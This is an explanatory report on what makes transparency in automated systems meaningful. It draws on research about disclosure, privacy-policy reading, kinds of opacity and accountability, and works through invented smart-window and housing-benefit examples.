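# Meaningful transparency in automated systems: what interfaces must do beyond disclosing information

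## Available information and usable information

An automated system is software, running alone or inside a device, that makes or shapes decisions or physical actions without a person directing each one. Lenders use automated systems to score loan applications, social media companies use them to pick the posts at the top of a feed, and local authorities use them to issue parking fines from camera images of number plates. At home they run heating, locks and lights. A connected device is a household or public object that has sensors or motors and exchanges data over a network. Together, these devices make up the Internet of Things (IoT).

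People who live with automated systems sometimes need to know what a system did and why. The usual response is disclosure, which means making information available, whether or not anyone can use it. For example, a manufacturer posts a manual online, or a bank publishes the factors in its credit model. Meaningful transparency requires more. *A Room With an Overview* (Norval and Singh, 2024) defines it as providing information in a way that suits users' needs and expectations, so that they can oversee, scrutinise and review the technology around them. Other authors define it differently, but most want the people who get the information to be able to understand what a system does, question it and respond.

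The recipients of information differ a good deal. They include the owner of a thermostat, a regulator and a court. They also include decision subjects, the people about whom a system makes decisions, who may never operate the system themselves. Someone whose loan application fails may see only a letter of refusal. That letter is her interface, meaning whatever a recipient meets and acts through, such as a screen, a voice assistant or a label on a box. A file that an engineer reads with ease can be useless to the tenant of the flat where the data came from. Whether information is accessible or understandable therefore depends on who is asking and what they want to do with it. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) accordingly treats transparency as always being of something, for some audience and for some purpose.

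The opposite of transparency is opacity, which is anything that keeps people from understanding a system. Secrecy is the familiar cause. Hayes and colleagues add that most people lack the technical knowledge to follow an algorithm, and that some machine-learning systems are too complex even for specialists to follow. Too much information can also make a system hard to understand. Disclosure addresses secrecy but does little about the other causes, and it can add to the excess of information.

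### Windows that open on a cold night

Norval and Singh presented this situation to respondents in a survey about smart homes. Someone wakes in the middle of a particularly cold night and finds that her windows have opened by themselves. They should open only when the indoor temperature passes a set level, and the room feels far too cold for that. One of the house's three indoor sensors has been giving much higher readings than the other two since just after midnight.

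The scenario gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the system averages the three sensors and opens the windows whenever the average exceeds 24°C. The living-room sensor reads 16, the hall sensor 17 and the bedroom sensor 41. The average is 24.7, so the windows open. Every component except the bedroom sensor has worked as designed.

Now suppose the manufacturer withholds nothing.

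| What the owner receives | What it contains | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The rule: windows open when the average indoor temperature exceeds 24°C | How the average could exceed 24°C in a cold house |
| Privacy policy | The kinds of data the sensors collect, and the companies that receive them | Everything about tonight |
| Raw log | Each sensor reading and each window movement, with times | Which lines matter, and whether 41 means a hot bedroom or a broken sensor |

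If each sensor records one reading a minute, the log grows by 4,320 lines a day, including 540 between midnight and three in the morning. The information she needs would fit in a text message: the bedroom sensor has read far above the other two since 00:10, it is probably faulty, and its readings caused the windows to open. Knowing this, she can take the sensor out of the average, which then falls to 16.5, shut the windows and order a replacement.

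The owner needs to know when the fault began, because it may have begun before the windows opened. With the other two sensors at 16 and 17, the third has to read above 39 before the windows move. A sensor stuck at 38 would be just as broken, but the windows would stay shut and the owner would stay asleep. An owner who looks only at the log entry for the opening may therefore miss hours of bad readings that the heating, or anything else relying on the same sensors, has also used.

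The log contains almost everything in the text message. But to get from the log to the message, somebody has to compare three streams of numbers, notice that one has diverged from the others, and judge that a fault is more likely than a hot bedroom. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, describe this work as the step from data to information. Data are differences that someone can perceive or measure, such as a 41 in a column of figures. Information, in their sense, is what an agent produces by interpreting and correlating data, and it has to be meaningful, comprehensible, accessible, useful and true.

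The last condition rules out the easy remedy of replacing the whole log with a single line in a phone app. Such a line could give the indoor temperature as 24.7°C and the windows as open. Anyone could read it, and it would match the system's own calculation exactly, but it would be false about the house, where no room is anywhere near 24.7°C. Turilli and Floridi argue that organisations should disclose how they produced a piece of information along with the information itself, chiefly so that outsiders can check whether the process was accurate and fair. That disclosure would also help here, because an app that showed 24.7 as the average of 16, 17 and 41 would make the problem obvious.

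### Nominal and effective transparency

Researchers studying government and organisations made the same distinction well before smart windows became a concern. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022), whose work on the subject goes back to the 2000s, separates nominal from effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation complies, or appears to comply, with the relevant laws and standards, but obstacles to understanding keep the information from reaching its audience. It is effective when an audience can access, understand and use the information.

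Heald graphs nominal and effective transparency over time. They rise together at first, but then nominal transparency keeps climbing while effective transparency levels off and falls. He calls the gap between them the transparency illusion. He explains it partly by arguing that organisations under reporting rules become skilled at reporting in the approved way, so their scores improve whether or not anybody learns more. In his example, the United Kingdom scores highly in international assessments of fiscal transparency, yet for more than 25 years the Treasury denied that its reason for favouring public-private partnerships, in which private firms finance public projects, was to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this had been the key motivation. By the same logic, a window maker that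 published its manual, privacy policy and logs would look better on a checklist with each document, without helping the owner find her faulty sensor.

Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) draw a similar distinction in *Managing Opacity*. They call information visible when it is available, approved for release and accessible. Information is available if someone recorded an event and stored the record. It is approved if someone agreed to release it because of a law, an industry norm or a sense that release is right. It is accessible if outsiders know that it exists, can find it under some sensible classification, have the skills to retrieve and interpret it, and can do all this without unreasonable effort. The paper distinguishes visibility from transparency, which implies that outsiders can follow the chain of activity and decisions that led to an outcome.

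Classification, one item on that list, accounts for much of the owner's difficulty. Stohl and colleagues recount that in the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three separate catalogues, and the third listed books in the order they had arrived. A reader who wanted a book from that part of the collection had to go through the titles one by one. A raw log is also in order of arrival, so the owner has no heading under which to look up "sensor that disagrees with its neighbours".

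Their stronger claim is that visibility can reduce transparency. Past some point, adding more information that is available, approved and accessible hides the important items among the trivial ones, sometimes by accident and sometimes by an organisation's design.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) presents Stohl's distinction between visibility and transparency as another way of putting Heald's. The comparison is broadly fair, but the two distinctions do not match exactly. Stohl and colleagues count the skill to interpret data as part of accessibility, and accessibility as part of visibility, so a log that the owner cannot interpret is not fully visible to her. The remaining gap between visibility and transparency is mostly a problem of quantity and attention. Heald makes understanding and use part of effective transparency, so his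 version is easier to apply to a householder with 540 lines of readings. Both works also draw the divergence as a curve, but the curves illustrate an argument and do not plot measurements. Experiments are needed to show how often disclosure lowers understanding.

### Seeing into and seeing through

Turilli and Floridi note that "transparent" has conflicting meanings. In business ethics and information management, it refers to information that people can see, while in computer science, a process is transparent when the user does not see it. The computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote the best-known defence of the second sense. In *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993), he wrote that a good tool is an invisible tool, and gave the example of glasses, whose wearer looks at the world and not at the lenses. In a 1991 article for Scientific American, he had pointed to the computers already at work in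 light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens, and predicted a network of such machines, most of them "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor", which is a fair description of a connected home.

In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish two senses of transparency. A system has reflective transparency when people can see into it, so as to understand and control how it works. It has transparency-in-use when people can see through it, focusing on their task without noticing the tool. The two are in tension because the first requires attention to the system and the second requires attention to be elsewhere. A product can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. In their account, Facebook's ranking algorithm lets people keep up with friends so smoothly that they barely notice it, but gives them very little view of why they see the posts they see.

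Turilli and Floridi call the two meanings of transparency irreconcilable, and as definitions of one word they are, but a product can have each property at different times. Andrada and colleagues use the example of a route-finding app. A driver in traffic needs the app to stay out of the way, and it would be dangerous if it kept interrupting her to explain its routes. When she is planning the trip at home, she may well want to know why the app recommends one road over another, and to change how it selects them. A technology does not have to offer high degrees of both kinds of transparency at the same moment, which Andrada and colleagues doubt is possible.

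For months the windows are a good tool in Weiser's sense, opening on warm afternoons without the owner ever thinking about them. On the cold night, the same quality leaves her with nothing to look at. Flyverbom (2016), in *Transparency*, quotes a warning from Bolter and Gromala, two writers on digital design, that an unnoticed interface may hide the system's operation just when the user needs to see it. An unobtrusive design is fine as long as the user has a way to inspect the system, such as tapping the open-window icon to bring up the three readings.

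### Explainability and accountability

Explainability is narrower than transparency, though the term is often used in its place. It concerns how a model, the part of a system that turns inputs into an output, arrived at a given output. Researchers pursue it either by building models simple enough for people to follow or by adding methods that generate an account of what a complicated model did. Murray-Rust and colleagues regard it as one limited means to transparency. They object that most such explanations are hard for lay people to understand, cover the inside of the model but ignore its surroundings, and offer no way to change anything. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, likewise treat explainability as one of four facets, alongside the way companies communicate a system's workings, the literacy of the audience and the law.

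The window controller is explainable without any special method, because its rule is one line long and the owner could check the arithmetic by hand. But her trouble comes from a sensor outside the model, and even a perfect explanation of the averaging would not by itself lead her to it. A credit-scoring model's calculation may be far harder to explain, but the same problem can occur. An applicant can receive a correct account of how the model weighed her income and still not learn that the income figure belonged to somebody else.

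Accountability is a relation in which one person or organisation has to answer to another for what it did. Turilli and Floridi place it among the principles that depend on information, since nobody can judge an action without knowing its outcome. But information does not create the duty to answer. The owner may establish which sensor failed and when, write to the manufacturer, and hear nothing back. If a contract or a law obliges the manufacturer to reply, repair the sensor or pay for the lost heat, she can use the readings from 00:10 onwards as evidence.

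## Why disclosure often fails to inform people, and what it still does

### Terms that nobody reads

The owner of the smart windows probably agreed to their privacy policy without opening it, as most people do. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), which studied the problem for the British government, reports estimates ranging from less than one per cent to roughly 20 per cent for the share of people who open online terms or privacy policies. Some of the lowest estimates come from watching people instead of asking them. The team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households and found that only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened a licence agreement.

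Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people would notice plainly unacceptable terms when joining a social network. They invented a network called NameDrop and invited 543 undergraduates to join. Students could open the privacy policy or use a quick-join button to accept it without seeing it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, where the researchers had planted clauses that let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent of the students missed these clauses.

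*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes a second experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that reports worrying more about online privacy. The privacy policy now allowed NameDrop to switch on the user's camera or microphone at any time, and the terms of service demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ".

| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
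|---|---|---|
| Joined without opening the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81.4 seconds |
| Agreed to the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Agreed to the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

The second privacy policy ran to 7,727 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would get through about 290 of them in 70 seconds. The averages overstate typical reading time, because half the students who opened the policy spent 14 seconds or less on it. Yet Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2019 survey in which 65 per cent of respondents over 50 said that they read privacy policies.

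Signing up to NameDrop carried little risk, which weakens the result somewhat. The researchers told the older participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterwards. People taking a paid survey also have a reason to hurry. But browsing data from real software shoppers show a similar pattern. Students who declined NameDrop's terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading the terms may have put them off, or suspicious people may read more.

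### Plainer notices

Lawmakers and consumer groups have mostly responded by asking for better writing. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether it helps. They hired a market research firm to run an online survey on risky sexual behaviour, under the pretence of helping to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw either one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. All six versions described the same policy but differed in how far they followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type.

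The policy allowed the researchers to sell respondents' answers, give them to insurance companies and leave them unsecured, but simplifying it had little or no effect on how well people understood it, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had. Chilton told the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* that respondents were "very pleased" with the policy, and that the people who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too. He and Ben-Shahar had expected this result. Ben-Shahar had already written a book against disclosure requirements, and they feared that readers would distrust a result that suited the researchers, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

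Disclosure can fail to inform people even when they read it, as a companion experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler suggests. They asked 1,441 American users of email and social media to read extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of email. Some people got an older, vague version and others the explicit current one. There was evidence that they read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many believed that they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they had read the vague version. Strahilevitz attributes this to lay people relying on what they already expect companies to be allowed to do, whereas lawyers look at the language.

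A newer paper, *User-friendly yet rarely read*, compared the original consent screens for a health company's chatbot with two simplified versions. Interviews suggested that both simplified versions could improve usability and understanding. The study then randomly assigned 761 people to one of the three versions. As the title indicates, people rarely read even the user-friendly screens.

How a disclosure is presented can still matter. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of 64 people ticked an agreement box without following the link to the policy. Other participants were shown the 451-word text directly and spent close to a minute on it. There is also no settled meaning of "simple". Spurlino (2024), in a presentation to a Federal Trade Commission conference, argues that researchers must first work out how to measure a disclosure's complexity,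 so a null result for one set of writing tips does not rule out every other design. But the experiments do undermine the hope that better prose alone will inform people who came to do something else.

### Six kinds of opacity

Waldman (2018) calls privacy policies confusing, inconspicuous and inscrutable, which are three different complaints. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, sort the causes of opacity more systematically. This report adds the lending examples below to illustrate their list.

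| Kind of opacity | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An organisation conceals details for commercial reasons | A bank treats its scoring formula as a trade secret |
| Illiterate | The reader lacks the technical knowledge | The bank publishes the formula, but the applicant cannot follow it |
| Intrinsic | The machine's workings do not match human reasoning | The model weighs thousands of features together, and even its engineers cannot put the result into words |
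| Unwitting | Nobody realises that the wider process matters, so nobody records it | No record exists of why the bank chose its cut-off score |
| Strategic | An organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way | The bank answers a complaint with 900 unsorted pages |
| Inadvertent | An organisation does the same without meaning to | The bank sends applicants a report written for its engineers |

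A duty to publish directly addresses only intentional opacity. When opacity is unwitting, the bank has no record to publish, although a duty to keep records would help. Strategic and inadvertent opacity are worse problems for legislators because disclosure can create them. An applicant who receives 900 pages has to read them whether or not the bank meant to overwhelm her, though the bank's intent may matter a great deal to a regulator.

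Cobbe and colleagues take the last two kinds from Stohl and colleagues, whose claim that more visibility can mean less transparency is known as the transparency paradox. Suppose, for example, that the owner of the smart windows can check ten lines of the raw log a minute. She needs 54 minutes to check the 540 lines recorded between midnight and three o'clock. If the manufacturer sends the whole day's log of 4,320 lines, she needs more than seven hours. The full log contains everything in the shorter one, but she is less likely to find the faulty sensor before she gives up.

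The strict form of the paradox, in which disclosure lowers understanding, has less evidence behind it than its frequent mention suggests. In the experiments on notices, disclosure mostly just failed to raise understanding. A closer match comes from American lending law, which requires lenders to state the annual percentage rate (APR), a standard measure of the yearly cost of credit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, cite a study in which borrowers' knowledge of the APR rose while their knowledge of the finance charge in dollars declined, possibly because the APR drew attention away from it.

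Disclosure can fail for reasons outside the document, such as timing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a hospital unit that uses one consent statement for all its varied procedures and hands it to patients just before treatment, when few are in a position to reconsider. NameDrop likewise showed its policies when people wanted to get into the site. For the window owner, the information came too early. She could have read every document at installation, but her question did not arise until the cold night.

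Disclosure can also fail to inform people when it is fragmented. The company that made the windows, the company that made the sensor and the company that stores the readings may each publish an accurate account of its own part, leaving the owner to work out how the parts fit together. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such piecemeal transparency may bring less benefit than people hope. They also point out that people often have little real choice about submitting to an automated decision. Someone who depends on housing benefit has nowhere else to apply, even if she learns exactly how the authority scores her claim, though knowing this may help her challenge a mistake.

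### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider use these observations to make a general argument against mandated disclosure, a regulatory technique in which a lawmaker requires one party to give another a standard package of information before a decision. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, covering mortgages, surgery, dog breeders and driving schools. They accept that information sometimes helps people, but argue that mandated disclosure rarely works because it depends on a long series of unlikely successes.

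Disclosure informs people only if eight steps succeed. The lawmaker has to pick the right information and write a workable rule. The organisation has to interpret the rule, collect the data and present it well. The recipient has to read the result, understand it and use it. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all eight would succeed 43 per cent of the time. If the reading step succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the top of the Behavioural Insights Team's range, the figure would drop below 10 per cent. These probabilities are made up, but they show why improving one step, such as the wording, may achieve little.

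A good example is the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics so that students can choose a safe one. Colleges struggle with the categories because they must count an aggravated assault once for each victim but a robbery once for each incident, regardless of the number of victims. The reports give totals instead of rates, which makes large colleges look worse than small ones. A college that encourages students to report crimes also looks more dangerous than one that does not. As a result, even a student who reads every report carefully could be misinformed.

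Greater effort by the discloser does not necessarily solve the problem either. In one study, researchers posted patients information about how American health plans pay their doctors, telephoned them, quizzed them and repeated what they had got wrong. Patients learned a lot, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions. People also face many disclosures, each of which might be worth reading if it were the only one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a man named Chris Consumer who reads them all, from the label on the toaster cord to the terms of his daughter's soccer league, and has no time left in the day.

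Ben-Shahar (2017) applied the argument to automated systems in testimony for a congressional hearing on algorithms. He said that lawmakers had tried simplifying disclosures for decades without success, and advised them to look for remedies other than disclosure and transparency.

In a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, *TMI?*, the law professor Ryan Bubb accepts that their criticisms are important but rejects a presumption against disclosure. He wants rigorous tests of which disclosures work. That seems the better conclusion, since failures in hospitals and mortgage offices do not show that disclosure fails everywhere. The case against disclosure is also strongest for standard notices that people receive, without asking, before a decision. Someone whose bedroom is freezing at three in the morning has her own question and good reason to read the answer, though she may still have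 trouble understanding it.

### Seeing without knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question whether seeing inside a system yields the knowledge needed to govern it, an objection that would apply even if everyone read every disclosure. They list ten limits to transparency as an ideal.

Disclosure can fail to inform people because even full access to a system doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", the company's engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault lay. Disclosure can also go out of date. A system's source code, training data and test data are a snapshot, and a system that keeps learning from new data may already behave differently. Ananny and Crawford draw on education research to argue that people come to understand a complex system by interacting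 with it and seeing how it responds, as children do with building blocks. On that view, people learn more from a system they can question or try out than from a document about it.

An organisation may also disclose a harmful practice and continue it if nobody has the power to make it stop and embarrassment does not deter it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. These companies have so far resisted calls for transparency, partly because a fact about someone is often impossible to trace to its source once it enters that market. Disclosure also burdens individuals, who are expected to find the information, interpret it and judge its significance, usually alone.

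Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system as well as inside it, at the connections between code, data, staff and institutions. This approach suits cases like the faulty window sensor, which nobody could find by studying the averaging rule. But looking across a system requires more access than looking inside one component, and Ananny and Crawford write that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Their argument is against stopping at disclosure, and it gives an organisation no good reason to withhold anything.

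### Where disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, did roughly what Bubb asks for. They compared eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international, that require organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries or pollution. They call this targeted transparency, to distinguish it from general rights to see government records. They began as sceptics and ended up calling themselves pragmatists, because they found some costly failures and some policies that clearly worked.

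Effective disclosure policies differed from ineffective ones in how they linked information to action. Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" that runs from the publication of a fact to a reduction in risk. People see the fact and make different choices, and the organisation notices and has a reason to change what it does. A policy can fail at any point in this cycle. The effective policies gave people facts they wanted, at a time and place where they could act on them, so the information became part of a decision they were already making. A hygiene grade displayed at a restaurant does this, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and the owner knows they see it.

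The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 were easy to read, but when the level went up, millions of Americans had no idea what they should do. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure schemes were more likely to weaken than to improve over time. The schemes that grew stronger had organised groups representing users, comprehensible content, and some benefit for at least some of the organisations that had to disclose.

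Through this cycle, disclosure can also help people who never read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that published ratings of medical care might improve treatment even if patients rarely consult them, since hospitals will presumably want good reviews. An experiment like NameDrop cannot detect this kind of effect because it measures what individual readers notice.

Disclosure reaches further when specialists read it. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, compare journalists, academics, regulators and campaign groups to fire alarms, because they examine material that most citizens could not interpret and call in parliaments or courts when they find something wrong. Busuioc and colleagues have in mind cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background.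 Wrongly accused families went bankrupt and had their children taken into care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. If a model is secret, outside experts have to guess how it works by reverse-engineering it, which makes it harder for them to raise the alarm.

Somebody still has to examine the disclosed information and raise the alarm, and *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) treats a critical audience as a condition of algorithmic accountability. Such audiences do not represent the public impartially. In *Transparency With(out) Accountability*, Shkabatur observes that professional interest groups and industry representatives dominate the American process for commenting on proposed regulations because they have the money and expertise. She also criticises Data.gov, the Obama administration's open-data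 site, for letting agencies choose which "high-value" datasets to release. Under such a rule, agencies can publish thousands of datasets and withhold any that would embarrass them. Expert readers can understand technical material that lay readers cannot, and can sort through some of the clutter, but they cannot analyse data that an agency withholds.

### Explanations in place of disclosure

When raw information is too hard for most readers to understand, an organisation can give them an explanation instead, but Busuioc and colleagues think this can make matters worse. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders see the original material, from a logic of communication, in which the organisation keeps the material and describes it. The description may be far easier to understand, but the organisation chooses what goes into it and outsiders cannot check it.

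An example from before the age of AI is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, the bank resisted giving access to raw information and maintained that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. That sounds much like meaningful transparency, but it also left the bank in control of what the public learned.

With complex models, the same thing can happen by technical means. A common way to explain a model's output is to build a second, simpler model that approximates it, but the second model may use different input features. For example, a bank's secret model might rely heavily on applicants' postcodes. To explain its decisions, the bank trains a simple model on income alone, which reproduces 95 per cent of them because income and postcode are correlated in its region. The bank then tells a rejected applicant that her income was too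 low. She understands the explanation, but it is not the reason the bank rejected her. She cannot discover this because she has no access to the original model.

Busuioc and colleagues criticised the transparency rules in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output, but it defined users as the organisations that used a system, such as a benefits office, and not the people it assessed. A supplier could arguably comply by providing instructions for reading the results and some statistics on accuracy, while revealing little about how the system reached those results. The draft also gave affected individuals no right to obtain information about a system. The Act as adopted differs from the draft, so not all of these criticisms apply to the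 duties now in force.

Defenders of secrecy argue that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps people cheat. If a tax authority publishes its rules for selecting audits, for example, evaders will file returns that narrowly avoid selection. Busuioc and colleagues answer the second point with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that gaming a well-designed score means doing what the score is meant to encourage, as when a borrower improves her credit rating by clearing her overdraft. Systems that are easy to cheat tend to rely on poor proxies, such as water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud. Rudin's argument works better for credit than for audits, where a cheat can learn which false figures go unexamined. Some material may therefore have to be disclosed only to a regulator or a court.

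Busuioc and colleagues overstate how much they disagree with Ananny and Crawford. They quote the pair as calling it "unnecessary and always insufficient" to look inside a system, but Ananny and Crawford wrote "sometimes unnecessary". Both groups argue that disclosure alone does not produce accountability. They differ mainly over whether the more pressing danger is that people will mistake access for understanding or that companies will use the difficulty of understanding as a reason to refuse access.

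If the manufacturer tells the window owner that her bedroom sensor is faulty, she can act on that without seeing the log. But if the manufacturer says she set the temperature wrongly, she has reason for doubt, because it would have to pay for a faulty sensor. She can then trust the message only if the readings exist and someone independent can inspect them. In that sense, meaningful transparency requires disclosure, though not necessarily to the public. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), in *State of the Evidence*, describe a definition by the public-administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen under which a system is accessible when independent experts can inspect it, whether or not its code is public.

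Disclosure becomes a problem when it replaces other measures to inform and protect people, as when a legislator counts a published policy as protection or a company answers a question with a large number of files.

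## Criteria for meaningful transparency

Researchers set different tests for meaningful transparency, and an invented case of a refused housing benefit claim helps to compare them.

A council helps with the rent of people who earn no more than £1,500 a month. Its automated system adds up the wages a claimant's employer reported for the calendar month and refuses the claim if the total exceeds the limit. One claimant earns £1,100 every four weeks. Her employer paid her on 1 May and again on 29 May, so the system counted £2,200 and refused her claim. The council's letter lists both payments, the total, the limit and the deadline for requesting a review. However, the reviewer checks only the council's addition, which was correct.

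She can see where the £2,200 came from, which many refusal letters don't show. But she earns about £1,190 a month on average, well under the limit, and she would qualify in June, when she has only one payday. The same thing can happen to anyone paid every four weeks, because a year has 13 such paydays and only 12 months.

### Information that suits its recipient

Cobbe and colleagues start from accountability. They use a model by Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can discuss it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a professional body, an elected assembly or a member of the public. The information that the actor provides has to meet four conditions:

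- It is relevant to the particular relationship between actor and forum.
- It is accurate, which includes being complete and representative.
- It is proportionate, so that its detail matches what the forum needs to know.
- It is comprehensible to the forum.

Cobbe and colleagues call this "useful transparency". Murray-Rust and colleagues, who trace several earlier uses of the term "meaningful transparency", regard this line of work as the most developed.

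Cobbe and colleagues model their approach on English administrative law, in which a court usually asks whether an authority reached its decision properly, and seldom whether the decision was right. The authority must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A judge can often check this without understanding how a model works, but she needs to know who chose the factors and why. The account therefore has to cover the whole process, from commissioning the system to investigating its effects. Sometimes applicants cannot learn even the basic calculation. Cobbe and colleagues mention one in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside company and counted as protected intellectual property.

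Proportionality is the hardest condition to apply because it gives no scale. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes one attempt to find a scale, with 29 respondents at Geneva University Hospitals. They wanted more transparency the more deeply AI intervened in care, from informing a patient to deciding on treatment. They saw the greatest risk in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but demanded more transparency for treatment. Their demands seemed to follow the consequences for the patient more closely than the immediate risk. By the same reasoning, a council would owe a fuller explanation for a refusal than for a reminder to return a form. The respondents were a single self-selected panel, so views at other hospitals may differ.

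Norval and Singh start from users and want them to be able to respond to what they learn, for example by changing a device's settings, stopping it from sharing data, exercising legal rights or going to court. Their approach suits a smart home, where the person who runs the system usually also lives with the results. In a benefits office, the official uses the system but the claimant lives with the results, so a "user-centred" design could serve the official without helping the claimant. The approach covers claimants only if "user" is read as "recipient".

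*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) also puts users first but adds a condition of honesty. It calls for information that is understandable to its recipient, helps explain what she has seen the system do, and is true, sufficiently comprehensive and free of intent to deceive. Honesty overlaps with accuracy but also covers motive. Suppose the council had written only that the claimant's income in May was above the limit, knowing that many people would take this to mean they should not apply again. The sentence would be accurate, but if the council chose it to save money, it would not be honest. A motive is harder to check than a figure, so a regulator would find this condition difficult to enforce on its own.

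### From one decision to the whole system

A good explanation of a single decision may reveal little about the system that produced it. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem in content moderation, where social media platforms remove posts or suspend accounts for breaking their rules. The study analysed 380 reports that users had sent to a campaign website between 2015 and 2017. In 108 of them, the user was unsure what content had led to the sanction, and only half of the users were confident that they understood what the platform had done. Facebook told one Australian, who ran a page with many contributors, only that a post contained "malicious or misleading content". The user had to guess whether this meant a post about American politics or one about a Chinese power grid. Everyone in the sample had chosen to complain,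 so the figures do not show how common such confusion is among all users.

Suzor and colleagues want platforms to tell users which content broke the rules, which rule it broke, how the platform found it, and who or what made the decision. They accept that revealing some of this can be dangerous. When the internet company Cloudflare passed on the names of people who had reported hate speech on a neo-Nazi website, those people became targets of harassment.

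Better notices would still explain only one decision at a time. Platforms also publish totals, such as the number of posts removed, but nobody can judge from a total whether the decisions were good. Suppose the council decides 10,000 claims and reports that it refused 780, or 7.8 per cent. It refused 150 of the 1,000 claimants who are paid every four weeks (15 per cent) and 630 of the other 9,000 (7 per cent). Nobody could see this difference from the published figure or from any one refusal letter. A researcher with a list of individual decisions that included pay frequency could find it in minutes.

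For this reason, Suzor and colleagues see transparency as part of a process of accounting to many stakeholders. Users need notices about their own cases, while researchers, journalists and campaign groups need detailed data on large numbers of decisions, so a platform has to provide both to satisfy them all.

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, focus on the relationship between provider and user rather than on the information disclosed. They treat transparency as communication in which the provider signals that it is trustworthy and willing to answer for what it does. Whether the user should believe the signal depends on the provider's record over time, including whether it tells the truth and whether it exploits people who depend on it. They found that Google's privacy policy explained in readable detail what information the company collected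 but was vague about the most important point, why it collected it, giving reasons such as improving the user's experience.

Felzmann and colleagues adapt a list by the researcher Adrian Weller of what different groups want from transparency. A user may want to challenge a decision, while the organisation that deploys the system may want her to feel comfortable enough to keep using it. An explanation that makes her comfortable may also make her less likely to challenge a decision, which is a good reason not to measure transparency by how much people trust a system afterwards. The experiments that Felzmann and colleagues review show no consistent effect of transparency on trust. Explaining music recommendations made people more confident in them, but explaining art recommendations did not make people trust the recommender more.

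### Lived experience and action

Murray-Rust and colleagues write about civic AI, the use of AI in public services and city infrastructure. They call transparency meaningful when it is technically producible, relates to people's lived experience, and supports action.

The test of lived experience comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of the world as people encounter it. It requires finding out how residents make sense of a system before deciding what to explain to them. For example, people paid every four weeks think in terms of paydays, so a council that talked to a few of them might discover the problem with calendar months before it refused anyone.

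Action includes challenging a decision, protesting, leaving a service, correcting one's data and helping to redesign the system. Murray-Rust and colleagues add the "social sensemaking" by which people realise they belong to a group facing discrimination. They use freedom of information requests, which let people ask public bodies for documents, to show how much transparency depends on the recipient. Many individuals find both the process and the results opaque, but a committed citizens' group can use the same process to get information it cares about and knows how to interpret.

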